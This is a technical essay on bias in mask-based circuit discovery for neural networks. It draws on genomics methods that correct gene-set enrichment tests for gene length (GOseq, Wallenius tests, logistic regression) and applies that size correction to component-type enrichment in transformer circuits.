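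Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues calculated in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022) that Louizos and colleagues' setting for one type of image network opens 92% of the gates. They found that starting with 99% open gave a lower error at the same final density for ResNet50, another image network.

Other methods start closer to the threshold. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), a study of an image transformer, initialises the logits from a narrow distribution around 0.5 and keeps them between −1 and 1. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) also keeps its mask parameters in this range, but tunes the centre of the starting distribution.

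Starting values can also carry over bias from another method. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) removes edges with low attribution scores before it trains a mask on the rest. If the scores favour large components, the edges of those components will be overrepresented among the ones left for the mask.

Neither Yu and colleagues nor Ge and colleagues report their starting logits or the weight of their sparsity penalty, so their papers alone aren't enough to calculate the mask prior behind the LayerNorm result.

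### Gates that the task barely affects

If a unit has a large and consistent effect on the task, its gate will probably end up at the same value from any reasonable start. For the many units with little effect, the gate's final value depends on the penalty, the starting value and the optimiser.

With plain gradient descent, such gates may hardly move. The gradient of a sigmoid penalty is proportional to σ(*l*)(1 − σ(*l*)), so it starts about nine times smaller at a keep probability of 0.99 than at 0.9. Gallego-Posada and colleagues saw this problem in one image network, where a learning rate of 0.1 left the gates near their starting values and the final network was not sparse. Raising the rate to 6 moved most gates close to 0 or 1.

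Adam, a common optimiser, behaves differently because it divides each parameter's average gradient by the typical size of that gradient. Suppose the penalty contributes a constant gradient *p* and the task contributes only noise, with mean zero and standard deviation *v*. The average step is then approximately

learning rate × *p* / √(*p*² + *v*²).

The next table applies this formula to three groups of gates, all irrelevant to the task. Each gate starts at a logit of 2.2, and the learning rate is 0.01.

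| Task noise relative to penalty (*v*/*p*) | Average steps to reach the threshold | Average logit after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 220 | below 0 |
| 3 | 695 | below 0 |
| 10 | 2,210 | 1.2 |

If training stops after 1,000 steps, the circuit will contain nearly all the gates in the noisiest group and almost none of the others. A component type with noisier gradients can therefore look enriched even if none of its units matter to the task.

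This could have happened with LayerNorm in GPT-2, where one scale affects thousands of weights and its gate may receive unusually noisy gradients. In Ge and colleagues' circuits for hierarchical knowledge, the retention rate for attention fell from 47% in the 50% circuit to 4% in the 5% circuit, while the rate for LayerNorm fell only from 62% to 37%. The LayerNorm gates would close late like this if their gradients were noisy, but also if the task needed them.

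Weight decay, which shrinks parameters towards zero during training, can also close gates. Louizos and colleagues' version penalizes each open weight for its squared size, so training can lower the penalty by closing gates. When Gallego-Posada and colleagues aimed to close 30% of the gates in one layer, this effect closed about 60%. Stopping the decay term from influencing the gates brought the figure back to about 30%. Because the penalty depends on squared size, it would push hardest on gates that control large weights.

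### Stopping at a target density

Ge and colleagues stop training at a chosen sparsity, which produces a circuit of the requested size even if there is no circuit to find. Training may also end while many gates are still closing, in which case the circuit's composition depends partly on which types close fastest. Ge and colleagues used the same settings for circuits of different sizes, so their larger circuits may only reflect earlier stages of training.

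*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* raises its sparsity targets gradually over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps, then searches for the threshold that gives the desired density. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* instead searches for the number of nodes that reaches a target task loss. Under this second rule, if the method fails to find a good small circuit, it returns a larger one.

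A researcher could also adjust the penalty until training converges at the desired density, but this can be difficult. In one of Gallego-Posada and colleagues' image networks, the density stayed above 80% as the penalty rose by several orders of magnitude, then dropped suddenly below 40%. They therefore replaced the penalty with a constraint:

fraction of open gates in group *g* ≤ target density of group *g*.

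During training, the pressure on a group (the whole network, a layer or a component type) grows while the group's density is above the target and disappears once the group meets the target.

Constraints make the composition easier to control, but researchers can't treat a composition they set as a finding. In the digit-recognition network, a single limit of 33% for the whole network left 198, 233 and 100 open gates in the three groups, while a separate limit of 30% for each group left 243, 89 and 29. Separate limits are suitable for asking which heads matter, for example, but not for asking whether heads matter more than MLP blocks.

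Networks with different compositions can also perform about equally well. On ImageNet, Gallego-Posada and colleagues compared one 50% limit for a whole network with 48 separate limits of 50%. Both versions kept about 43% of the parameters, and their error rates were 27.5% and 27.9%. But the version with a single limit needed 58% of the original number of arithmetic operations, while the version with separate limits needed 38%, so the remaining parameters must have been distributed differently across layers.

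### Measuring the mask prior by component type

Researchers can estimate the mask prior by training masks under conditions where the task cannot explain the result. They can then compare each component type's retention rate at the same overall density. For LayerNorm in GPT-2, the rate to compare against is the 37% kept in Ge and colleagues' 5% circuits.

The simplest control removes the task loss and keeps everything else the same, to show the effect of the penalty, starting values and grouping. With identical starting values and the same penalty on every weight, the masks for all component types should close at about the same rate. This control would therefore miss any excess that comes from noisy task gradients.

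Shuffling the labels keeps those gradients but breaks the link between inputs and answers. The researcher should reshuffle at every step, because a mask with millions of gates might otherwise memorise a fixed set of wrong labels. Even then, the mask can reduce its loss by making the network's predictions uncertain, so its composition may partly reflect that simpler task.

A third control trains the mask on a network with reinitialised weights. This keeps the architecture and component sizes but removes everything the network learned. LayerNorm's scales normally start at 1 and its shifts at 0. Masking a shift of 0 changes nothing, so its gate receives no task gradient. Randomly reordering the trained values within each component would avoid this problem and preserve their overall magnitude.

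Finally, the researcher can repeat the real search from several starting values, such as keep probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99. If a type's enrichment changes substantially, the starting value partly explains the enrichment. Stable enrichment would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the penalty and gradient noise would be the same in every run.

*Sparse but Not Simpler* uses a different control, which randomly rearranges each learned mask within its location, such as the queries of one head or the hidden units of one MLP block. Because this preserves the number of open gates at every location, it can test whether the selected units matter but not whether the mask's composition is unusual.

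### Masks on untrained networks

In *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn trained DiscoGP masks on the speech models HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0. They also trained masks on encoders with random weights and a random, fixed output layer. The table gives HuBERT's test accuracy in percent. The unmasked encoder has a trained output layer.

| Task | Possible answers | Pretrained, unmasked | Pretrained, masked | Untrained, masked |
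|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voiced or unvoiced consonant | 2 | 94.1 | 96.9 | 86.5 |
| Vowel | 15 | 79.8 | 89.2 | 77.3 |
| Consonant | 24 | 78.2 | 79.4 | 57.4 |
| Keyword | 11 | 97.8 | 91.4 | 79.7 |
| Emotion | 4 | 63.4 | 63.5 | 58.4 |
| Real or fake speech | 2 | 95.0 | 96.0 | 89.0 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that the circuits reflect what the models learned in pretraining, because masks usually performed much better on pretrained encoders than on untrained ones. The gaps support this except for fake speech in Wav2Vec 2.0, where the untrained encoder scored 89% and the pretrained one 88.7%.

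The results also show that training a mask can create a working classifier without any learned weights. On vowels, a masked untrained Wav2Vec 2.0 reached 74.3%, while the unmasked pretrained model with a trained output layer reached 55.3%. A mask that performs well therefore does not necessarily isolate a computation that the original network used.

Wei and colleagues report the overall density of the masks on untrained encoders but not their composition, so it is unclear whether the decline in weight density from earlier to later layers that they found in pretrained encoders also occurs in untrained ones. If it does, the architecture or the mask prior could explain the decline. The accuracy gap doesn't show whether it occurs, because two masks can differ greatly in accuracy and still have the same mix of components.

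Cao and colleagues come closer to testing composition. They trained masks for three language tasks on pretrained BERT and on a version with a randomly reset encoder, then counted the attention weights left in each layer. In the reset encoder, the remaining weights were spread evenly across layers. In pretrained BERT, they clustered in lower layers for part-of-speech tagging, higher ones for grammatical dependencies, and higher still for recognizing names. All BERT layers are the same size, so the raw counts are comparable.

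The mask prior alone is therefore unlikely to explain the concentration in pretrained BERT, although the two sets of masks may have used different penalties. Cao and colleagues tried four penalties and chose the strongest that kept accuracy within 10% of fine-tuning, but on the reset encoder none of the four did so for dependencies or names. They also compared masks by depth rather than component type, so testing the LayerNorm claim would require repeating the comparison with separate retention rates for LayerNorm, attention and MLP weights.

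## How genomics corrects enrichment tests for gene length

Component size can affect both attribution scores and learned masks, so a fair test for overrepresentation must account for it. Young and colleagues showed that gene length biases enrichment tests on RNA-seq data and developed a correction called GOseq. The gene categories in these tests usually come from the Gene Ontology (GO), a public catalogue that groups genes by what their products do and where in the cell they act.

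### The hypergeometric test

In the same notation as for circuits, suppose a researcher selects the *n* of *N* measured genes that respond to a treatment, and *t* of a category's *T* genes are among them. If every set of *n* genes is equally likely, the probability of finding exactly *t* is

P(*t*) = C(*T*, *t*) × C(*N* − *T*, *n* − *t*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The numerator counts the selections with *t* genes from the category and the rest from outside it, and the denominator counts all possible selections. This is the hypergeometric distribution. The p-value is the total probability of *t* and every higher count. The same calculation also goes by the name of Fisher's exact test.

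Suppose that five of 20 genes belong to a category, and that six of the 20 are selected, including four from the category. There are 38,760 ways to choose six genes from 20. Of these, 525 (5 × 105) include exactly four genes from the category, and 15 include all five. The p-value is therefore 540 / 38,760, or 1.4%. A random selection would include 1.5 genes from the category on average, so the enrichment ratio is 2.7.

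With thousands of genes, a tiny excess can also produce a low p-value. *Length Bias Correction in Gene Ontology Enrichment Analysis Using Logistic Regression* (Mi, Di and colleagues, 2012) gives the counts for one very broad category in an experiment on prostate cancer cells. The category contained 11,765 of the 12,592 genes and 1,962 of the 2,080 selected ones. A random draw of 2,080 genes would include about 1,943 from the category. The p-value is about 4%, although the enrichment ratio is only 1.01.

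These p-values assume that every gene is equally likely to enter the selection, and differences in gene length violate that assumption in RNA-seq.

### Why longer genes are easier to detect

RNA-seq measures how active genes are by sequencing their transcripts, the RNA copies that cells make of them. It breaks the transcripts into fragments and counts the fragments, or reads, that match each gene. A gene's expected count is proportional to its expression level (how many transcripts the cell makes) multiplied by the transcript's length.

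The table shows two invented genes with the same expression level. A treatment raises the expression of both by 25%. The random variation is the standard deviation of the difference, assuming each count's variance equals its mean.

| | Short gene (1,000 bases) | Long gene (4,000 bases) |
|---|---|---|
| Reads without treatment | 100 | 400 |
| Reads with treatment | 125 | 500 |
| Difference | 25 | 100 |
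| Random variation | 15 | 30 |
| Difference / variation | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Approximate p-value | 0.10 | 0.0009 |

At a 1% cut-off, the researcher would select only the long gene. Dividing each count by the gene's length doesn't help, because it shrinks the difference and the random variation by the same factor. Young and colleagues found the same trend in data they had normalised this way. Garcia-Moreno, López-Domínguez and colleagues say in *Functional Enrichment Analysis of Regulatory Elements* (2022) that newer RNA-seq software reduces length bias. The software may improve the expression estimates, but it can't give short genes as many reads as long ones.

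The direction of the bias depends on how the researcher selects genes. Selecting them by the size of the change, without a significance test, can favour short genes instead. Short genes have low counts, which make their measured changes noisier, so more of these changes look large by chance.

Length bias affects a category only if its genes are unusually long or short, which is true of many categories. Mi and colleagues compared the lengths of genes inside and outside each of 4,249 categories and found a significant difference for 44.7% of them.

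### How GOseq works

GOseq replaces equal chances of selection with chances that depend on length. Young and colleagues demonstrated it on prostate cancer cells with and without androgen, a male sex hormone. The procedure has three steps:

1. Select the genes that respond to the treatment. Young and colleagues used a significance test for each gene and set the false discovery rate, the expected fraction of false findings, at 0.0001. Any other selection method would also work.
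2. Estimate how the chance of selection depends on length. Each gene receives a 1 if the researcher selected it and a 0 if not. GOseq then fits a smooth curve to these values, using length as the predictor. The result is the probability weighting function.
3. Draw random sets of genes of the same size as the real selection, with each gene's chance of entering weighted by the curve. For each set, count the genes that belong to the category. The p-value is the fraction of random sets with at least as many as the real selection.

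The curve in the second step is a cubic spline, which joins several cubic polynomials smoothly at points called knots. GOseq uses six knots and requires the curve to be monotonic, so it can't switch between rising and falling. Young and colleagues justify this requirement by noting that more reads always give a significance test more power. It also prevents the curve from following every random bump in the data.

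The weights must favour genes that are easier to detect, so that the random sets have the same bias as the real selection. Mi and colleagues describe GOseq's weights as inversely proportional to statistical power, but Young and colleagues use the fitted probabilities directly. Inverse weights would make the random sets favour short genes and so increase the bias.

GOseq keeps long genes in the test and leaves their scores unchanged. A category of long genes can still be significant, but only if it contains more selected genes than its members' lengths would predict.

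### The Wallenius distribution

Random sampling is slow for very small p-values. With 200,000 random sets, the smallest p-value above zero is 0.000005, which is too coarse to rank the strongest categories. GOseq therefore offers a faster approximation based on the Wallenius noncentral hypergeometric distribution.

The distribution describes drawing genes one at a time without replacement. At every draw, each remaining gene in the category is *w* times as likely to come out as each remaining gene outside it. Garcia-Moreno and colleagues give the formula, which in the notation above is

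P(*t*) = C(*T*, *t*) × C(*N* − *T*, *n* − *t*) × ∫₀¹ (1 − *u*^(*w*/*D*))^*t* (1 − *u*^(1/*D*))^(*n* − *t*) d*u*,

where *D* = *w*(*T* − *t*) + (*N* − *T*) − (*n* − *t*).

The quantity *D* is the total weight of the genes remaining after the last draw. When *w* = 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary hypergeometric distribution. GOseq sets *w* to the average fitted probability for genes in the category divided by the average for genes outside it.

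Suppose that the five category genes in the earlier example are long, so that *w* = 2:

| | Equal chances (*w* = 1) | Category genes favoured (*w* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected category genes among the six | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| Observed | 4 | 4 |
| Observed / expected | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| p-value | 1.4% | 8.4% |

The selection still contains more category genes than expected, but the result no longer passes a 5% threshold.

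The approximation gives every gene in the category the same weight, so it works best when the fitted probabilities vary little. When Young and colleagues corrected for length in the prostate data, they found very few differences in p-values or rankings between the approximation and 200,000 random samples.

GOseq's method of setting *w* also works best when only a small fraction of genes is selected. In the example, a *w* of 2 gives category genes a 44% chance of selection and the others a 25% chance, a ratio of only 1.8. Setting *w* to 1.8 would correct too little. The gap between *w* and this ratio shrinks as the selected fraction falls, but it could matter for a circuit that keeps a large part of a network.

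### What changed in the prostate data

Eight of the 25 most significant categories dropped out when Young and colleagues corrected for length, and eight others replaced them. The table shows four from each group:

| Category | Average length (bases) | Rank, standard test | Rank, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membrane | 2,571 | 16 | 702 |
| Metal ion binding | 2,734 | 17 | 255 |
| ATP binding | 3,133 | 12 | 113 |
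| Golgi membrane | 2,855 | 22 | 28 |
| Vesicle-mediated transport | 2,765 | 28 | 22 |
| Translation | 1,472 | 104 | 23 |
| Nucleosome | 1,345 | 64 | 14 |
| Translational elongation | 708 | 92 | 8 |

Some categories moved hundreds of places in the ranking, while others barely crossed the cutoff. For longer lists, about 20% of the categories differed between the two methods.

These changes show that the correction matters, but not that the new list is more accurate. To test that, Young and colleagues used liver and kidney samples that other researchers had measured with both RNA-seq and microarrays. Microarrays measure expression from the brightness of spots on a chip, and earlier work had found no length bias in them. GOseq's categories agreed with the microarray categories more often than the standard test's did. The p-value for the difference was 0.067, which is suggestive but misses the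 usual threshold.

The microarray results are also an imperfect reference. Young and colleagues acknowledge that microarrays probably favour brighter spots and genes with more probes. Raman, Pohodich and colleagues later found that microarrays overestimated expression differences in long genes by up to 23% (*Apparent bias toward long gene misregulation in MeCP2 syndromes disappears after controlling for baseline variation*, 2018).

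Young and colleagues also argue that their corrected categories better fit the known effects of androgen, partly because several involve making or secreting proteins. This is weaker evidence, since a biologist can often find a plausible explanation for a list after seeing it.

A simulation by Mi and colleagues gives clearer support because they knew the right answer. They simulated 10,426 genes in 40 categories of different average lengths and chose the truly changed genes at random, so no category was enriched. A test without length correction produced too many small p-values, mainly for categories of long genes. Both GOseq and the method Mi and colleagues developed produced about as many as expected by chance.

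### Logistic regression with length as a covariate

Mi and colleagues' method, GOglm, treats length as a confounder, a variable related to both of the things a researcher wants to compare. Length can create a false link between a category and the treatment only if it is related both to membership of the category and to the significance of a gene's response. The method therefore includes length in a regression. The documentation of methylGSA, a software package that adapts GOglm to another kind of data, sets out the equation. With gene length as the covariate, it is

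log(*πᵢ* / (1 − *πᵢ*)) = *β*₀ + *β*₁*xᵢ* + *β*₂*Lᵢ*.

Here *πᵢ* is the probability that gene *i* belongs to the category, *xᵢ* measures how significant the gene's response is, and *Lᵢ* is usually the logarithm of its length. The researcher fits the equation separately for each category and tests whether *β*₁ is zero. A positive *β*₁ means that, among genes of equal length, those with stronger evidence of a response are more likely to belong to the category.

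The outcome in this equation is category membership, which the treatment cannot change, so the regression measures an association and does not describe how genes are selected. An association is enough to test for enrichment because an association between two variables has no direction.

If *xᵢ* is 1 for selected genes and 0 for the others, GOglm performs much like GOseq. On the prostate data, the two methods' p-values had a correlation of 0.85, and they found 486 and 492 enriched categories out of 3,966. The categories that GOglm ranked highest had median gene lengths of about 2,900 to 3,600 bases, so the correction did not simply push categories of long genes down the list. Several of these categories concerned cell division, and gene length alone could not explain their excess of selected genes.

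The regression can also use the strength of the evidence for each gene, which makes a cut-off unnecessary. Mi and colleagues tested this with six simulated categories that were equally enriched but had different sizes of change. GOglm with log-transformed p-values ranked the categories by size of change, while GOseq did not. The better result depends on whether the researcher wants categories with many changed genes or with strongly changed ones.

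The scale of *xᵢ* also matters. The category with the largest changes had an average rank of 1.7 with log-transformed p-values and 9.0 with untransformed ones. P-values of 0.0001 and 0.01 are nearly equal on the untransformed scale, so most of the information about strong responses is lost.

GOseq lets the chance of selection follow any smooth monotonic curve in gene length, while the regression assumes that the log odds of category membership change linearly with *Lᵢ*. A category of mostly very short and very long genes would violate the regression's assumption.

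Both methods assume that gene length has no biological connection with the response. If a treatment does affect long genes more, the methods will remove some of that effect as bias. Mi and colleagues point out that no statistical test can verify this assumption. Researchers need outside evidence, such as measurements with a technology that does not favour long genes.

### Correcting for length or for total reads

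Length affects detection through the number of reads, which also depends on expression. A researcher can therefore use a gene's total read count instead of its length as the predictor in GOseq. In the prostate data, correcting for read count changed more than half of the significant categories, while correcting for length changed about 20%. Only one category, endoplasmic reticulum, was in the top ten with both the standard test and the read-count correction.

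The membrane category's rank depended heavily on this choice. It ranked 16th in the standard test, 702nd after correction for length and 1st after correction for reads. Its genes had a median of 91 reads, compared with medians of 187 to 353 for the standard test's top ten categories. Judged by their reads, the membrane genes were hard to detect, so the number selected was surprisingly high.

Young and colleagues say that researchers should always correct RNA-seq results for length, but that whether to correct for read count depends on the question. Length is a technical nuisance because a longer transcript produces more reads regardless of the treatment. Expression also affects detection, and ignoring it favours categories of highly expressed genes in almost any experiment. For example, the nucleus category ranked 3rd in the standard test but 4,303rd after correction for read count.

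Expression can also be part of the effect under study. Suppose one gene has 10 reads without treatment and 190 with it, while another has 100 in both conditions. Both total 200, so the fitted curve gives them the same chance of selection, but the first gene reached that total only because the treatment activated it. If a category contains many such genes, the correction will treat part of their response as ease of detection. Using only the reads from untreated samples would reduce this problem.

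A researcher can correct for length to test whether a category responds more than its transcript lengths would predict, or correct for reads to test whether it responds more than other categories with as much data. They might report both results, especially if a category's rank changes as much as the membrane category's did.

The Wallenius approximation is also less well suited to the read-count correction than to the length correction, because fitted probabilities vary more with reads than with length, so genes in one category can have very different chances of selection. Young and colleagues suggest that random sampling may be a better choice in that case, even with relatively few samples.

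### Cancer genes and uneven mutation rates

Cancer researchers look for genes that contain more mutations than chance would produce, because such genes may help tumours grow. In *Mutational heterogeneity in cancer and the search for new cancer genes*, Lawrence, Stojanov and colleagues (2013) applied the usual tests to 178 lung tumours and found 450 significant genes. These included 101 genes for olfactory receptors, which detect smells and are unlikely to cause lung cancer. The list also included the genes for the two longest human proteins.

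The tests already accounted for longer coding regions having more mutations, so length was not the direct cause. However, they assumed that every gene had the same mutation rate per base. Lawrence and colleagues found that rates varied more than fivefold across the genome and were higher in genes with low expression and in regions that cells copy late when they divide. Olfactory receptor genes and many very long genes have both properties.

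Collecting more data makes this error worse. Suppose the average rate is 10 mutations per million bases and a harmless gene has a rate of 20. If the gene has 1,500 coding bases, the expected count under the usual test is 2.7 mutations across 178 patients, while the true average is 5.3. The difference is about 1.6 standard deviations, which could easily be attributed to chance. With ten times as many patients, the counts are 27 and 53, which differ by more than five standard deviations.

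Lawrence and colleagues' method, MutSigCV, estimates a separate background mutation rate for each gene from its expression level and replication time, and allows for differences between patients. It reduced the list from 450 genes to 11. Researchers had already linked ten of these to cancer, and the eleventh, HLA-A, may help tumours evade the immune system. The shorter list is much more plausible, but that doesn't show how many real cancer genes the method missed.

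Correcting for size can therefore fail if size is only one of several influences on selection. The cancer tests corrected for the number of bases but not for properties that made each base more likely to mutate.

### Methylation arrays with unequal numbers of probes

DNA methylation is a chemical mark that can switch genes off. Arrays measure it at hundreds of thousands of sites, and many researchers count a gene as changed if at least one of its sites is significant. *Gene set enrichment analysis for genome-wide DNA methylation data* (Maksimovic, Oshlack and Phipson, 2021) reports that one common array measures between 1 and 1,299 sites per gene, with a median of 15.

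Suppose each site has a 0.1% chance of appearing significant when nothing has changed, and that sites are independent. A gene with one site then has a 0.1% chance of being selected, a gene with 15 sites has a 1.5% chance, and a gene with 1,299 has a 73% chance. Nearby sites often change together, so the real differences are smaller, but genes with more sites are still more likely to be selected.

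In *Gene-set analysis is severely biased when applied to genome-wide methylation data* (2013), Geeleher, Hartnett and colleagues demonstrated the bias with data on lung cancer and ulcerative colitis. Several categories that seemed enriched in the real data also seemed enriched after the researchers randomised it. Maksimovic and colleagues ran a similar check on randomly chosen sets of 50 to 10,000 sites, with 100 sets of each size. A correct test should find about 5% of categories significant at a threshold of 0.05. The hypergeometric test found too many, especially in sets of more than 500 sites. Replacing it with the Wallenius test, with weights based on the number of sites per gene, reduced the rate to 5% or less.

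They also found that weights alone don't correct for sites that lie where genes overlap. One such site, if significant, can add several genes to the selection. For example, one site belongs to 22 genes, all in the same category of 129 genes. With the usual counting, that site alone would make the category look strongly enriched. Their method, GOmeth, divides each site's contribution among its genes, so that each site counts at most once.

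*ebGSEA*, which describes another method for these data, argues against borrowing the RNA-seq correction. A longer transcript makes the measurement of a gene's expression more reliable, but an extra site doesn't make the measurements at the gene's other sites more reliable. In RNA-seq, a well-calibrated test selects unchanged genes at the same rate whatever their length, so the bias comes from real changes being easier to detect in long genes. On a methylation array, extra sites also create more chances for a false positive. ebGSEA avoids this by combining all of a gene's sites into one score before ranking the genes, which corrects the selection of genes as well as the enrichment test that follows.

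The same kind of bias affects studies of microRNAs, short RNA molecules that suppress other genes. Researchers often test whether the known targets of a group of microRNAs belong to particular categories. Garcia-Moreno and colleagues explain that most research on these targets is cancer research, so categories related to cancer and cell division tend to look enriched. *Bias in microRNA functional enrichment analysis* lists 40 studies that used the standard test on such targets, 26 of which mentioned the results in their abstracts.

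### The long-gene claim in Rett syndrome

Rett syndrome is a neurological disorder caused by mutations in the gene *MECP2*. According to *The Molecular Functions of MeCP2 in Rett Syndrome Pathology*, researchers first proposed in 2014 that the MeCP2 protein preferentially regulates long genes. Here, a long gene usually means one with more than 100,000 bases, including parts that are removed from the finished transcript. Researchers studying mice without MeCP2 reported that these genes tended to become more active.

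Raman and colleagues tested this claim on 15 datasets from ten studies, using the differences between normal mice as a baseline. They divided genes into groups by length, calculated the average change in each group, and checked whether it was larger between mutant and normal mice than between two sets of normal mice. The comparisons between normal mice often showed length trends too, and these largely overlapped with the trends in the mutants. Some groups of long genes differed significantly from the baseline, but more groups of shorter genes did.

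As a positive control, they checked that their method could detect a real effect in cells treated with topotecan, a drug that blocks an enzyme that helps unwind DNA. Long genes should need this enzyme more than short ones. Long genes became less active in the treated cells, and the trend remained significant after the baseline correction. The changes were 50% or more with topotecan but less than 15% in the *MECP2* data.

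Raman and colleagues suspected PCR, a step that copies genetic material before measurement. They compared three technologies by measuring about 680 genes in reference samples. RNA-seq and microarrays both overestimated differences in long genes, with p-values below 0.0000003 and 0.021. NanoString, which does not use PCR, showed no significant difference between long and short genes (p = 0.86).

The baseline comparisons used fewer samples than the comparisons between mutants and controls. In the mouse amygdala, for example, the baseline comparison used two normal mice in each group, while the mutant comparison used five mutants and five normal mice. Averages from two animals vary more than averages from five, so the baseline may have exaggerated how large a trend could arise by chance. A small real effect could therefore have gone undetected.

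The dispute continues. *Transcriptomic and Epigenomic Landscape in Rett Syndrome* describes a more recent study that used several biological replicates and again found that MeCP2 represses long genes with high methylation. This claim doesn't cover all long genes, and Raman and colleagues accept that MeCP2 may regulate some long genes. Their results still show that researchers need to compare controls with each other before attributing a length trend to a mutation, because the measurements can produce such a trend without one.

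### How often published studies use the wrong background

Correcting for gene length does not fix a test that uses the wrong background set of genes. *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis* (Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann, 2026) estimates that about 10,000 scientific articles a year report an enrichment analysis. In Wijesooriya and colleagues' audit, few of the overrepresentation tests had a documented, suitable background. Only 15% of all the analyses had no major flaw, counting other serious problems such as failing to correct for multiple tests. Wijesooriya and colleagues later expanded the sample to 1,630 analyses and found no clear link between an analysis's quality and the journal's rank or the number of citations.

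A reanalysis of an RNA-seq experiment on liver cells shows how much the background matters. The genome annotation listed 39,297 genes, but the experiment detected only 15,635 of them, of which 3,472 responded to the treatment. If a category of 100 detected genes responds at the average rate, about 22 of them will respond. Using all annotated genes as the background lowers the expected number to about 9, so this ordinary category looks enriched 2.5-fold.

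Wijesooriya and colleagues compared, in seven datasets, the categories that were significant with each of the two backgrounds. The average Jaccard index was 0.44, meaning that on average 56% of the categories significant with either background were significant with only one. Using the wrong background changed the results more than failing to correct for multiple tests did.

Researchers also disagree about whether to include genes that belong to no known category. Mi and colleagues left them out, while Young and colleagues kept them. In Mi and colleagues' prostate data, 16.9% of the genes with a category responded to the treatment, compared with 4.6% of the 10,102 genes without one. With both groups in the background, the overall rate is 11.4%, and an average category looks enriched about 1.5-fold. Some software makes this choice without telling the user. *Two subtle problems with overrepresentation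 analysis* reports that clusterProfiler dropped genes without a category from the background by default, which lowered enrichment scores and puzzled users who had supplied a longer list.

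## Testing component types when size and type coincide

GOseq corrects tests of gene categories for gene length, and the same calculation could correct tests of component types for component size. No published circuit study appears to have tried either GOseq's weighted draw or a regression that includes size, so how these corrections would work on circuits is an inference from the statistics.

Current practice does not account for component size. *Induction Meets Biology* averages each component's score over 500 pairs of inputs and repeats the search with five random seeds. Repetition can show that a circuit doesn't depend on the sample, but a size bias would recur with every seed. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library with 13 discovery algorithms. The record the library passes from discovery to evaluation contains the task, model, algorithm, kind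 of unit, scores and settings, but no measure of component size.

### From genes to components

The parts of the gene test correspond to parts of a circuit analysis as follows:

| Gene test | Circuit test |
|---|---|
| Gene | Unit of selection |
| Gene category | Component type |
| Genes that respond to the treatment | Units in the circuit |
| Background list | Candidate pool |
| Transcript length | Number of weights |
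| Total read count | Gradient scale |
| Probability weighting function | Chance of selection as a function of size |

Correcting for size has a slightly different meaning for circuits than for gene expression. A longer transcript makes a change in expression easier to detect without making the change larger. A large component, however, may do more than a small one, so its high score can be accurate. For circuits, the correction therefore tests whether a method selects a component type more often than it would select other units of the same size, rather than removing a measurement error.

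### A worked example

Suppose a method chooses among 1,000 units, 100 of them of type A. It keeps 100 units, and 30 of those are of type A. If every unit were equally likely to be kept, the expected number would be 10, so the enrichment ratio is 3. The hypergeometric probability of finding at least 30 is about 0.000000002.

Now suppose that type A units are larger, and that size alone makes each remaining type A unit three times as likely as each other remaining unit to be drawn next. This is a Wallenius distribution with *w* = 3. Its mean *μ* approximately satisfies

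1 − *μ*/100 = (1 − (100 − *μ*)/900)³.

The left side is the fraction of type A units left after the draw, and the expression being cubed is the fraction of other units left. It is cubed because type A units run out at three times the rate of the others. The solution is about 23.4, so the 30 observed units are only 1.3 times as many as expected.

| Weight of type A units (*w*) | Expected number | Observed / expected | p-value |
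|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 0.000000002 |
| 2 | 17.5 | 1.7 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 23.4 | 1.3 | 0.056 |
| 4.4 | 30.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The result depends almost entirely on the weight *w*. At *w* = 2, the excess of type A units is still convincing. At *w* = 3, it is just short of significance at the usual 5% level, and at *w* = 4.4 there is no excess.

Young and colleagues could estimate the weights from thousands of genes of many lengths, most of them outside any given category. Suppose instead that all type A units have one size and all other units have another. The fitted curve would have only two values, the 30% retention rate for type A and the 7.8% rate for the rest, and GOseq would set *w* to their ratio, about 3.9. The expected number would be 27.6 and the p-value about 0.3, so GOseq would find no significant enrichment. This would happen even if the method had chosen type A units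 entirely for their function, because the fit attributes the whole difference in retention to size.

### Why the data cannot separate size from type

A regression has the same problem, and the algebra shows why. Let *πᵢ* be the probability that unit *i* enters the circuit. Let *Aᵢ* be 1 for an MLP block and 0 for an attention head, and let *sᵢ* be the logarithm of the unit's number of weights. The model is

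log(*πᵢ* / (1 − *πᵢ*)) = *α* + *βAᵢ* + *γsᵢ*.

The coefficient *γ* measures the effect of size, and *β* measures the effect of being an MLP block with size held fixed. A claim that MLPs are overrepresented for reasons other than size is a claim that *β* is positive.

Within one transformer, all heads usually have the same size *s*ₕ and all MLP blocks the same size *s*ₘ. The size of any unit is then *sᵢ* = *s*ₕ + (*s*ₘ − *s*ₕ)*Aᵢ*, and the model becomes

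log(*πᵢ* / (1 − *πᵢ*)) = (*α* + *γs*ₕ) + [*β* + *γ*(*s*ₘ − *s*ₕ)]*Aᵢ*.

A researcher can estimate the two quantities in brackets but not *β* and *γ* separately. If *γ* rises by 1 and *β* falls by *s*ₘ − *s*ₕ, with a matching change in *α*, every predicted probability stays the same, so the coefficients are not identified. More prompts would give a more precise estimate of the second bracket but would not help separate *β* from *γ*.

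Li and Subramani's circuits show how much this matters. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average EAP-IG circuit for ARC Challenge contained 17.1 of the 28 MLP blocks and 52.9 of the 672 heads (Li and Subramani used the top 10% of nodes). The odds of selection were therefore about 18 times as high for a block as for a head. A block has 72 times as many weights, so the effect that remains for type depends on how size is assumed to affect the odds:

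| Assumed effect of size on the odds | Odds ratio from size alone | Remaining odds ratio for MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 18 |
| Proportional to the square root of size | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Proportional to size to the power 0.68 | 18 | 1 |
| Proportional to size | 72 | 0.25 |

All four assumptions fit the circuit equally well. The method strongly favours MLP blocks under the first assumption, but selects them less readily than their size would predict under the last.

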